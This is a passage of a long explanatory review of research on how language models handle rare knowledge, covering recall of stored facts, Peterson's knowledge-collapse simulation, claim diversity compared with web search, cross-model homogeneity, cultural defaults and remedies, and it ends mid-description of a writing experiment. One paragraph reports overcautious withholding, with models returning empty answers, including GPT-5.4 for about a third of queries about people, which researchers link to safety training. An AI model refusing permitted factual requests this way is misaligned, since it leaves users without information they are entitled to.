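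More writing about a subject does not necessarily make models more likely to include the less common account. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in a public web corpus. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common account was associated with a 15-point rise in answers that gave both accounts. The same increase for the more common account was associated with fewer failures, but also a 4-point fall in answers that gave both. These are correlations, and the corpus is a stand-in for the companies' training data.

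Omitting an account is not always a loss, because the team checked that credible sources reported each account, not that it was true. One question is how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a same-sex marriage bill at its first reading. An early report gave 78 and later ones 80, so a model that answers only "80" may have kept the correction. In another, a jail sentence and a suspended sentence for two fashion designers count as rival accounts, although one report had only left out that the sentence was suspended. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how much worthwhile disagreement models lose. But few users tell an assistant to list every account it recalls, so models may omit rival accounts more often in everyday use.

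Models did better when the disagreement was itself well known. Thirty of the 32 gave both common estimates of the death toll of the 1918 flu, 50 million and 100 million. None gave both reported years, 1975 and 1978, for Mary Leakey's discovery of the Laetoli footprints, a trail left by early human relatives in Tanzania.

The account a user receives can also depend on the language they ask in. *Same question, different history* (2026) covers rival national claims to inventions, such as the Russian claim that Alexander Popov invented radio. A model named Popov when asked in Russian but not when asked in English, so a person asking in English would not have learned of the Russian claim, although the model could produce it. Asking in a claimant's own language benefited the less powerful side of a dispute the most.

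### Stored but not said

Calderon and colleagues counted a stored fact as recalled only if a model could also answer questions about it without being shown the passage that leads up to it. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. The gap between popular and rare facts was 21 percentage points for recall but only 5 for storage.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model had to succeed on only one of two tasks to show storage but on all four questions to show recall. But the same rules applied to rare and popular facts, so they don't easily explain why models were so much worse at recalling rare ones.

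Reasoning before answering seems mostly to help a model recall facts it has already stored. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones. Across the reasoning models tested, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, but at most 20% of those that had seemed not to be stored.

Models sometimes leave out facts they have stored because they answer cautiously. When Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high reasoning effort, its recall rose from 17% to 31%, partly because it returned an empty list for 15 of 500 subjects instead of 90. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. But GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, far more often than for any other kind of subject, and the researchers suspect safety training is the cause.

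When a model gives a wrong answer, the right one may still be among its less likely words. In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues looked for it in two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. They took 500 confident errors from each model, meaning wrong answers to which it gave a probability of at least 95%. For each error, they ranked every possible next token by probability and found the position of the true answer's first token.

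| Model | Median rank, common facts | Median rank, rare facts | Rare answers ranked below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 16 | 19% |

Position 42 is still high in a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, but it is of little practical use because the wrong answer has nearly all the probability. Top-p sampling at 90% would usually discard the right answer. When Huang and colleagues took a sample of such questions and generated ten new answers to each at a temperature of 0.7, only about 6–7% of the answers were correct.

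A high rank is also weak evidence that the model has stored the fact. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, often split a rare name into short fragments, and a fragment such as "K" could rank highly because thousands of other names begin with it. The low ranks are easier to interpret. Huang and colleagues attribute them to gaps in what the models know, which is plausible for models of this size. In Calderon and colleagues' test, the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, had failed to store 23% of the facts, and the smallest, with 1 billion, had failed to store 85%. Small models are probably missing much of the tail, while the largest models have stored most rare Wikipedia facts but often fail to produce them.

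Post-training seems to make alternative answers harder to reach. In five pairs of models, Huang and colleagues found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after post-training as before. In one family built on Llama 3.1, the average entropy of the first token fell from 3.6 to 1.9, equivalent to a drop from about 38 equally likely tokens to 7. Many of the lost options were presumably wrong or meaningless, but the base model's wider spread at least showed its uncertainty.

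Pan and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results don't show whether a model lacks a missing account or has stored it but left it out. Reasoning raised the share of questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave both accounts by 14 points, so it must have stored some of the accounts it had left out. In two very small models, reasoning slightly lowered the share. One of them gave both reported birth years for Frederick Douglass, 1817 and 1818, when it answered directly, but settled on 1818 as the accepted year after reasoning. On 206 questions, no model gave both accounts, and some of those accounts may not be stored in any of the models.

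A more specific question or more reasoning may bring out an account that a model has stored, but an account it never stored has to come from new training or retrieval. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made a model's accuracy depend much less on how often a fact appeared in its training text, though the search tool still did somewhat better on facts that more documents mentioned.

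## Twenty-seven models compared with web search on 155 topics

Society doesn't lose a rare fact that models leave out as long as people can find it elsewhere and still look for it. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) asks what would happen if easy access to AI answers led many people to stop looking. Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they believe is available and useful. The definition includes beliefs because an archive does a society little good if everyone thinks it isn't worth consulting.

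### Peterson's simulation

Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people decide whether to learn something and how. Those who do their own research get a random point from anywhere on the curve. Those who ask an AI system pay less, but their point comes from the curve with its tails removed. By default, the system cuts off everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, which is over 40% of the curve.

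Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent points, whatever their source. People get a larger reward when their point brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, so a point from a neglected tail is rewarded well. They also see the rewards from each method in the previous round, and can go back to research if AI answers stop adding anything. This choice is the main difference from model collapse, since a model can't choose its own training data.

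Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that existing public knowledge is all there is to know, and the AI system's cutoffs narrow to match. A generation can also represent one step in a chain of AI systems, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article.

Peterson measures how far public knowledge, p, ends up from the truth, q, with the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx

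It is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI answers cost as much as research, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if they are half the price. A 20% discount therefore leaves public knowledge about 2.3 times as far from the truth, which is the paper's main number. (For half price the paper gives 3.2 times, but its own distances imply more than four.)

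These numbers depend on settings that Peterson chose for illustration, so the conditions that stop the collapse are more informative. When the model has no generations, public knowledge loses part of its tails but doesn't keep getting worse. If people quickly notice that research is more valuable, they can make up for a large discount. If the AI system cuts off only what is beyond two standard deviations, roughly 5% of the curve, it does very little damage. Peterson concludes that society can limit collapse if people keep seeking out niche knowledge, if AI systems don't rely on one another's output, and if that output represents the full range of knowledge as well as possible.

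In a small initial test of how much of the long tail real models cut off, Peterson asked four early models what philosophers think human well-being depends on. Across five versions of the question, the models named Aristotle 4,779 times and the Persian philosopher Avicenna 83 times. Asking for "diverse" philosophers made little difference. Naming a region, such as the Islamic world, raised the evenness of the answers from 0.55 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 means every name is equally common.

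### Counting claims

Wright and colleagues ran a far larger study, which they first posted in October 2025. They collected more search results for it in January 2026. They wanted to know how much variety a population would see if many people asked a model about the same topic, each in their own way.

The 155 topics included about ten for each of 12 countries, such as the Berlin Wall, K-pop and the Tigray War, and about 30 general ones, such as free speech. The researchers inserted each topic into 200 prompt templates from real ChatGPT conversations. The 27 models came from OpenAI and from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The newest was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Each model answered every prompt once from memory and once with retrieval, for a total of 1.7 million responses.

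Another model processed the responses in three-sentence passages and split each passage into separate claims, about 40 per response and nearly 70 million in total. An automated judge, which the researchers had compared with human ratings, scored the quality of this step at 4.7 out of 5 and estimated that the model missed about one claim in every four passages.

Wright and colleagues next grouped claims that meant the same thing. They used mutual entailment, which treats two claims as the same only if each follows from the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" follows from "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989", but not the other way round, so these are two claims. Similarity of wording is a poor guide to meaning, because a standard similarity score rates "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial at 0.94 out of 1. The software compared each claim in turn with the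 six most similar earlier ones, and either added it to the group of its best match or started a new group.

This method overstates variety somewhat. About 14% of the claims left ungrouped belonged in an existing group, according to the automated judge. The error may also favor web search, since web pages have many authors, who probably word the same point in more ways than one model does, and unusual wording is harder to match.

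Finally, Wright and colleagues calculated the effective diversity of the groups, after making the samples comparable. After 200 responses, a repetitive model has already made most of the claims it will ever make about a topic, while a varied model is still making new ones. Comparing equal numbers of responses would therefore understate the varied model's lead. To avoid this, the researchers estimated each sample's coverage, the probability that the next claim would belong to a group already in the sample. For large samples, their formula is very close to

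coverage = 1 − f₁/n,

where n is the number of claims and f₁ is the number that appear only once. If 400 of 1,000 claims appear once, coverage is about 60%.

Coverage ranged from about 20% to 80% among the models. For each topic, the researchers randomly discarded claims until every model's coverage matched the lowest. The web pages usually had less than 20% coverage to begin with, and discarding claims can't raise it, so the figures for search are underestimates.

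### Models against search

For the search baseline, Wright and colleagues typed only the topic's name into Google and collected the text of the top 20 and top 40 results. The table shows the effective number of claims for an average topic. The figures for the average model and the top 20 results come from the study's regression, which adjusts for differences between models.

| Source | Effective number of claims |
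|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Top 20 Google results | 2,333 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 Google results | 3,110 |

The top 40 search results were at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. GPT-5 was slightly more diverse than the top 20, but Wright and colleagues call the two comparable because the search figure is an underestimate. Whether search is more diverse than the best model therefore depends on how many pages people read. The 40 pages for an average topic contain about half a million tokens, the length of several novels. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found people rarely look past the first ten results, and often not past the first three.

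On the other hand, the study probably understates what a population of searchers would find, even if each of them reads only a few pages. It gave the models 200 different prompts for each topic but gave Google only one query. In practice, people search for different aspects of a topic. Someone interested in the Berlin Wall might search for escape tunnels or graffiti and find pages far outside the top 40 results for "Berlin Wall".

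In September 2025, Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,706 queries to search products that people use, comparing Google's ordinary search with five AI search systems. The AI systems often covered a range of concepts similar to Google's. On trending topics, ordinary Google results covered 67% of the concepts, a version of GPT-4o that always searches covered 72%, and a version that decides whether to search covered 51%. Concepts are broader than claims, though, so a system could mention every concept and still leave out most of the unusual details.

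AI search also draws on mostly different pages from ordinary search. Only 18% of the sources returned by either Google's AI Overviews or its ordinary results appear in both, according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). Someone who switches between them may lose some sources and gain others, which a comparison of totals would not show.

### Release date, size and retrieval

Newer models made more varied claims in three of the four families. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, both released in 2025. GPT-5's effective diversity was more than five times GPT-4o's. Qwen models hardly changed, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models became less diverse. The study doesn't show what OpenAI and Google changed to produce the increases.

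Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones. Models with up to 8 billion parameters effectively made about 220 more claims per topic than medium-sized models, and those with 27 billion or more made about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same likely claims whenever someone asks about a topic.

Mistakes could also explain part of this difference. Wright and colleagues didn't check whether claims were true, so an invented date counts as much toward diversity as a correct but little-known one. Small models store fewer facts, so they have more gaps to fill with invented ones. They also did worse than large models at giving both accounts in Pan and colleagues' test. Choosing a small model to preserve the long tail would therefore be premature.

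Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, counted only valid answers and found little variety. They asked ten models to write about well-known members of various professions, such as a chemist, and compared the names with lists on Wikipedia. A model given the same prompt ten times typically produced two to four different valid names. Together, the models covered 2% to 24% of each list. Raising the temperature didn't add much variety, but asking for alternatives did. Repeated requests for new names also produced more errors, and 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid.

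The professions test is demanding, because a person asked for a famous physicist would probably say Einstein too, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison. A prompt for one example also leaves less room for variety than one for an essay. Still, Qwen's errors show that a count of distinct answers can be misleading if nobody checks the answers.

Retrieval increased the average model's effective diversity by 656 claims, or about 70%. Part of this gain may come from the setup, because different prompts tended to retrieve the same paragraphs and Wright and colleagues shuffled the order of all sufficiently relevant ones to give the model more varied material. A commercial assistant that keeps sending people to the same few pages would gain less.

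The gain also depends on who wrote the pages. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), a study from the marketing firm Graphite, simulated models that retrieve articles based on their own earlier answers. In one version, a model answered a question ten times using web pages, then expanded one of the answers into an article. That article replaced one of the pages for the next round. When GPT-5.2 was asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, its ten answers at first named varying sets of people, but after five rounds they all named the same ones. xQc had gone from appearing in half of the answers to all of them, and Ninja had disappeared.

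Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended with essentially the same response every time. Even one article by the model could start this collapse, because models cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality. No simulation collapsed without such articles. But the simulations also left out new human writing, which would slow the collapse on the real web, and most of the questions were about the best products, businesses or people. Answers to such questions may converge more easily than accounts of the Tigray War.

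### Whose knowledge appears

When models answered from memory, their claims were about equally varied for most countries, but more varied for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. The measure can't distinguish wide knowledge of a country from uncertainty about it, which may lead a model to make different claims each time. For Ethiopia, especially good knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because models did poorly on BLEnD's questions about daily life there.

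Retrieval helped most for the United States, India, Russia, France and China, and for the general topics. Countries whose search results were more varied gained more from retrieval, with a correlation of 0.73. Wright and colleagues think the search location is the likely reason for the differences between countries, because they set Google's region to the United States, which may have ranked pages from other countries lower. But they didn't repeat the search with another region. The web may also contain less English text about some of the topics, in which case changing the region would do little.

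To see whose knowledge the models were repeating, the researchers matched claims the models made from memory with claims in Wikipedia articles on the same topics. They did this for the United States and eight countries with a large Wikipedia in a language other than English, then measured the effective diversity of the matched claims. English Wikipedia was better represented than the local-language one for five of the eight countries, and there was no clear difference for the other three.

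The prompts were all in English, which put local-language knowledge at a disadvantage. A model may name Popov as the inventor of radio in Russian but not in English, so Russian prompts might have produced more of the claims in Russian Wikipedia. Article length may also matter, because the study measured the variety of matched claims, not the share of each article that the models reproduced. A longer English article could therefore score higher even if the models drew equally on the English and local-language articles. Still, the result describes what an English speaker gets. Someone who asks in English about Brazilian history will mostly read what English Wikipedia contains, and little of what only Portuguese Wikipedia has.

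### What this means for Peterson's prediction

The increase since 2023 weakens one of Peterson's premises, that models naturally produce output near the center of what people know. If one company's models can become five times as diverse in a year, their narrowness is not fixed by the technology. In Peterson's simulation, a model that cuts off less of the tails also does less damage to public knowledge.

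Effective diversity doesn't measure how much a model cuts off, though. Peterson's simulated system never produces an idea from beyond the cutoff. A real model could make many more claims about the Berlin Wall and still never make some of the rarest ones, just as top-p sampling removed two of the five wedding customs in the invented region but left the rest well mixed.

The topics are also relatively well documented, since Wright and colleagues required each country-specific topic to have a reasonably substantial article on English Wikipedia. The study can therefore detect a rare claim about a well-known event, but not the loss of a subject as obscure as Nettlemas. Models could have become more varied on every topic in the study without improving on subjects that only a few documents mention.

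Search's lead over GPT-5 also doesn't confirm the prediction. It supports the premise that models offer less variety than a source they might replace, but the collapse Peterson describes also requires people to give up that source, fail to notice what they miss, and pass on a narrower idea of what there is to know. Wright and colleagues studied text rather than people, and compared separate models rather than generations that learn from one another.

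*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* comes closer to testing the generational part. The researchers divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 small models, then retrained the models on their pooled output ten times. A single model was best at predicting real Wikipedia text at first but deteriorated quickly, and over the ten rounds the group of four did best. Adding 10% of original text in each round slowed the decline, but having more models helped more. The models in the main experiment had only 125 million parameters, and no people were choosing what to read, so the result applies more to chains of AI systems than to human generations.

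Knowledge could collapse even if a model's answers were perfectly varied. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe one way this could happen. When people work out a problem for themselves, they also add a little to their community's general knowledge. An AI agent that gives good advice for their particular situation removes the reason to make that effort, so the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. A critique, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), accepts that the risk is real but argues that the outcome depends on how much less effort people make when AI helps them, which the economists didn't measure. It also questions their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge of its own.

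## Similar answers from different companies' models

Someone who finds one assistant's answers narrow can try another company's, but that only helps if the second model's answers are different. Wright and colleagues measured each model's variety separately, so they didn't examine whether different models give different answers.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of the question, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that models from different companies often produce the same ideas. They collected 26,070 English queries from a public set of chatbot conversations, choosing ones with many possible good answers, such as requests for slogans and stories. They then had every model answer 100 of these queries 50 times each. The main results cover 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

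The researchers compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Answers to different queries typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

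The study's best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". On a two-dimensional map of the 1,250 answers, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The researchers also collected 31,250 human judgments of answers, 25 for each answer or pair of answers, and people often disagreed. They compared these judgments with scores from reward models, which rate answers during post-training, and from language models acting as judges. Both sets of scores matched the average human rating less well when people liked several answers about equally or disagreed about them. A developer who trains on such scores could push a model toward one answer when people like several others just as much.

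Some of that drop is expected, though. When answers all have nearly the same average rating, there is little variation to predict, so any imperfect judge will look worse on them.

### How similar would different ideas be?

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models and collected new ones from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. A language model labeled what each answer compared time to. A river was the dominant image, appearing in 90% of the original answers and 81% of the new ones, followed by a long tail of other images. Weaving appeared in only 3% of the original answers and 14% of the new ones.

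The less common images appeared mostly in answers that listed several metaphors. The 750 new answers contained 37 images, with an effective diversity of 6.2, but 132 of them listed several metaphors, and most of those came from five models. The 617 answers that gave one metaphor used only 11 of the 37 images, with an effective diversity of 1.9. Someone who asked most of these models for a single metaphor would therefore almost always get the river.

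Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the baseline. Two answers to the same query share a subject and usually a length and tone, so they will be far more similar than answers to unrelated queries even if their ideas differ. The team compared same-query answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lowest averages that Jiang and colleagues had found between models. But only 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests. Some convergence remains after the correction, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

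The original study also had no human answers to the same queries. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that makes the same comparison may be accurately reproducing what is most common in human culture. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the responses and didn't use them.

### Seven models and 102 people

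In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. For the main analysis, they kept one model from each of seven companies so that closely related models would not exaggerate the similarity.

The three tests ask for unusual uses for objects such as a fork, a chain of words each suggested by the one before, and ten unrelated words. Software scored originality by how much an answer's words differed in meaning from the prompt or from each other. Variety is the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the answers of two different people or two different models.

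| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual answers were slightly more original than people's on two of the tests and slightly less original on the third. As a group, however, the models' answers were much less varied than people's on all three, which a user who sees only one answer cannot notice.

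Part of the gap on unusual uses comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, variety was 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for people. This gap is about half the original and is harder to attribute to style.

Models from different companies seemed to give almost no more variety than models from a single company. On a longer list of objects, variety was 0.445 across companies and 0.441 among five of Meta's Llama models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

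### Convergence from 2023 to 2026

The models in both original studies are now old. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different companies' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on prompts asking for unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the *Artificial Hivemind* queries. The researchers used one answer per prompt and did not control for length, so longer lists of uses from newer models could explain some of the larger drop.

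*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether a single similarity score is enough to determine if models give similar answers. The researchers had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. Similarity scores from embeddings of whole answers had a correlation of 0.42 with these ratings, while scores from matching the answers sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.61.

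They then compared 18 models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 25 measures of content and style. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within).

Each D is the average distance between two answers, which are either chosen at random from all prompts, given by different models to the same prompt, or given by one model to the same prompt. N is 1 when different models' answers to a prompt differ no more than one model's repeated answers, and 0 when they differ as much as answers chosen at random.

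For whole-answer embeddings, the distance was 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.101 between answers from the same model, so N was 0.905. For overlap in exact wording, N was only 0.341. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. But Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies here too, because random answers mostly concern other subjects, which raises N. By raw embedding distance, answers from two models were 74% further apart than two answers from one model.

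The trend also depends on the measure. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between five families of open models fell by 10% when measured on whole answers, in line with Patel and colleagues' result, but rose by 9.6% when measured on sentences. The models grew apart on 14 of the 21 between-model measures that clearly changed, most strongly in vocabulary and in how they open and close an answer. Meanwhile, each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of 22 measures.

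For these models, repeating a question has become less useful, and asking a second model perhaps slightly more so. The models are fairly small, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently. Wright and colleagues found that factual claims became more varied in some newer models. Their finding is compatible with repetition becoming less useful, because they varied the prompts instead of repeating one.

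### Why the answers are alike

The usual explanation begins with post-training. Developers want a model to produce answers that score well without moving too far from the original model. In the standard version of this training, the ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where p(y) is its original probability, r(y) is its reward, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first. The usual way of converting preferences into rewards gives a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the first answer becomes about 58 times as likely as the second. A 60% majority of raters thus turns into 98% of the model's answers. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, but the example shows how a mild preference can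 nearly eliminate an alternative.

Raters' preference for familiar text would make the narrowing worse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favor text that base models find likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If this preference adds α ln p(y) to the reward, it raises the original probability in the formula to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, this squares every share, as a temperature of 0.5 did for the wedding customs in the invented region. Hiring more raters wouldn't help if they all shared the preference.

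Comparisons of models before and after post-training support the claim that it narrows their answers. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found that post-training reduces the diversity of concepts in models' output. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found narrowing in text and code, but it did not analyze the models' full training sets, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from the training data.

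The results for Olmo 3 suggest that raters' tastes are not the whole cause. Karouzos and colleagues found that the version trained to imitate two other models lost most of its variety before preference training, which then removed another 4% of the base model's variety. Preference training removed 23% in the version with a wider mix of sources, but GPT models had judged some of the preference pairs. When the developers skipped both imitation and preference training and used only reinforcement learning, the model kept 93% of its variety.

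Training a model to imitate examples doesn't necessarily narrow its output either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that the output can be less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and dataset. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter at least as much as the training method.

Different companies' models may settle on the same answers because they have shared web data, similar designs and overlapping training methods, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI legal judgments. Developers also train their models on the output of other developers' models. Olmo was trained on output from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the version with wider sources was also trained on output from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

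These are plausible causes of the similarity, but nobody has established how much each contributes. A convincing test would require training models that differ only in their data, or only in their raters, and comparing their answers. Outsiders can't make that comparison with commercial models because companies don't publish most of their training details. Some of the similarity could also come from human writing, if river metaphors already dominate what people have written about time.

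### Which culture is the default?

Models that give the same answers could also choose the same countries. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked 1,320 cultural questions in each of 24 languages to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. A typical question was what traditional dances exist in a region, and the model was told to choose the region and answer briefly.

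Most answers concerned countries where the language of the question is official. In the other answers, Japan was mentioned most often (13,261 times), followed by the United States (9,518) and India (3,940). Five models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, two mentioned the United States more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned each 1,493 times.

The title overstates the pattern. The American total leaves out every answer in English, because English counts as a language of the United States. Across the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan leads the United States by 10,368 mentions to 8,782, and most of that lead comes from questions in Chinese and Russian. Each country is ahead in 11 of the 22 languages.

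Even so, a default that alternates between Japan and the United States is not simply Western. It also seems to conflict with the American default in *The Culture Within*, but the tasks are different. A model may assume an American user when answering a question about dinner time, but pick Japan when choosing an interesting example. People who don't name a country are probably asking the first kind of question more often.

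Models mentioned fewer countries and regions when questioned in languages with less online text, with an average of 157 per model in English and 41 in Assamese. In Assamese, 83% of references were to India, where the language is spoken. That focus might suit a user in Assam, but an answer about India could still include nothing specific to Assam.

The researchers also compared base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. In 10 of 12 comparisons the post-trained version mentioned more places, but in 11 of 12 it spread its answers less evenly among them. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters went from 109 places to 174, while its evenness fell from 0.78 to 0.66. The tail therefore grew by a simple count, although the most common places took a larger share of the answers. Base models may mention fewer places partly because more of their answers are unusable. In the Olmo models,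 most of the concentration appeared when they were trained to imitate example answers.

Even when a user names the country, a model may stress things that matter less to the people who live there. *Cultural Authenticity*, a Google study by MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), used a survey that asked people in nine countries which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. The researchers sorted the replies into 11 categories, such as food and religious rituals, and did the same with 425 descriptions of each country from each of three models.

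On average, buildings and other physical places made up 45% of what people mentioned, and social customs made up 14%. The models' answers were spread much more evenly across the categories. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched residents' priorities less closely as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend.

The survey question mentioned artifacts first, which may have encouraged people to think of monuments. People also wrote short replies about their own identity, while the models gave longer answers to a range of requests. A long description can touch on almost every category and so look evenly spread, regardless of what the model emphasizes.

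MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues also report that the three models' errors had correlations of about 0.97, and conclude that switching models would hardly help. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers calculated each error by subtracting the same human figures from a model's figures. If 56% of Japanese replies concern places and the models give that category about 8%, 10% and 12%, all three errors are large and negative even though the models differ. The models' even coverage of the categories would be enough to produce high correlations.

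Models from different regions do differ in some of their defaults. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models prioritized values such as autonomy, while Chinese models prioritized values such as harmony.

### Getting variety back

The easiest remedy is a different prompt. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the best score. Variety on the unusual-uses task rose from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about 42% of the gap with people. Originality scores also rose, but they don't measure whether the uses would work. Telling the models to be bland also increased variety, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come simply from changing the default prompt.

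Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, on 12 topics. The most effective was an instruction to write as a poet known for unexpected images, which raised the effective rank of the pooled answers (roughly, the number of distinct patterns in them) from 44 to 120.

The effect on ideas was much smaller. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Among the answers that a labeling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the proportion of all answers that it couldn't classify roughly doubled. The new prompts seem to have done more to make the most common ideas less frequent than to bring out new, rare ones. The researchers didn't test how good the metaphors were.

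Asking a model for many answers at once brings out more of the less common ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one version, verbalized sampling, which involves asking a model for several answers with a probability for each, then picking among them at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on simple questions with many correct answers, where a single reply covered about 6% of them. A list of up to 100 answers covered 93% when the prompt asked only for all the answers, and 87% when it also asked for probabilities.

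Coverage doesn't measure the errors in long lists. Models make more errors when pressed for new answers, as Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar found with names, and few users would want to check a hundred answers themselves.

Training can also restore some of a model's default variety. The Olmo version trained on wider sources started from the model that had already narrowed by imitating two teachers, and the new examples restored a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost. Later training stages then removed more than the new examples had restored. Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes made when the model is used can't repair the loss on their own, but they tested only switching off the model's reasoning, not rewording the prompt or asking for a list.

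Other methods build variety into the training data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting training examples, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many valid answers.

The tradeoff between variety and quality is clearest in Olmo's stories. Sixteen stories from the base model were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, while sixteen from the finished models were as varied as about 2.6. But the judge model nearly always picked the finished models' stories over the base model's. The version trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety, but its stories beat the base model's only about half the time. Its training hadn't rewarded good stories, so this result doesn't prove that better stories have to be more alike.

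## Writing and speech after people use AI

Models from different companies give similar answers, but those answers can narrow human culture only if people adopt them. Researchers can test whether people do by giving AI suggestions to some writers but not others and comparing what the two groups write.

### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports such an experiment with 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: descriptions of their favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o in gray, each at most ten words long.

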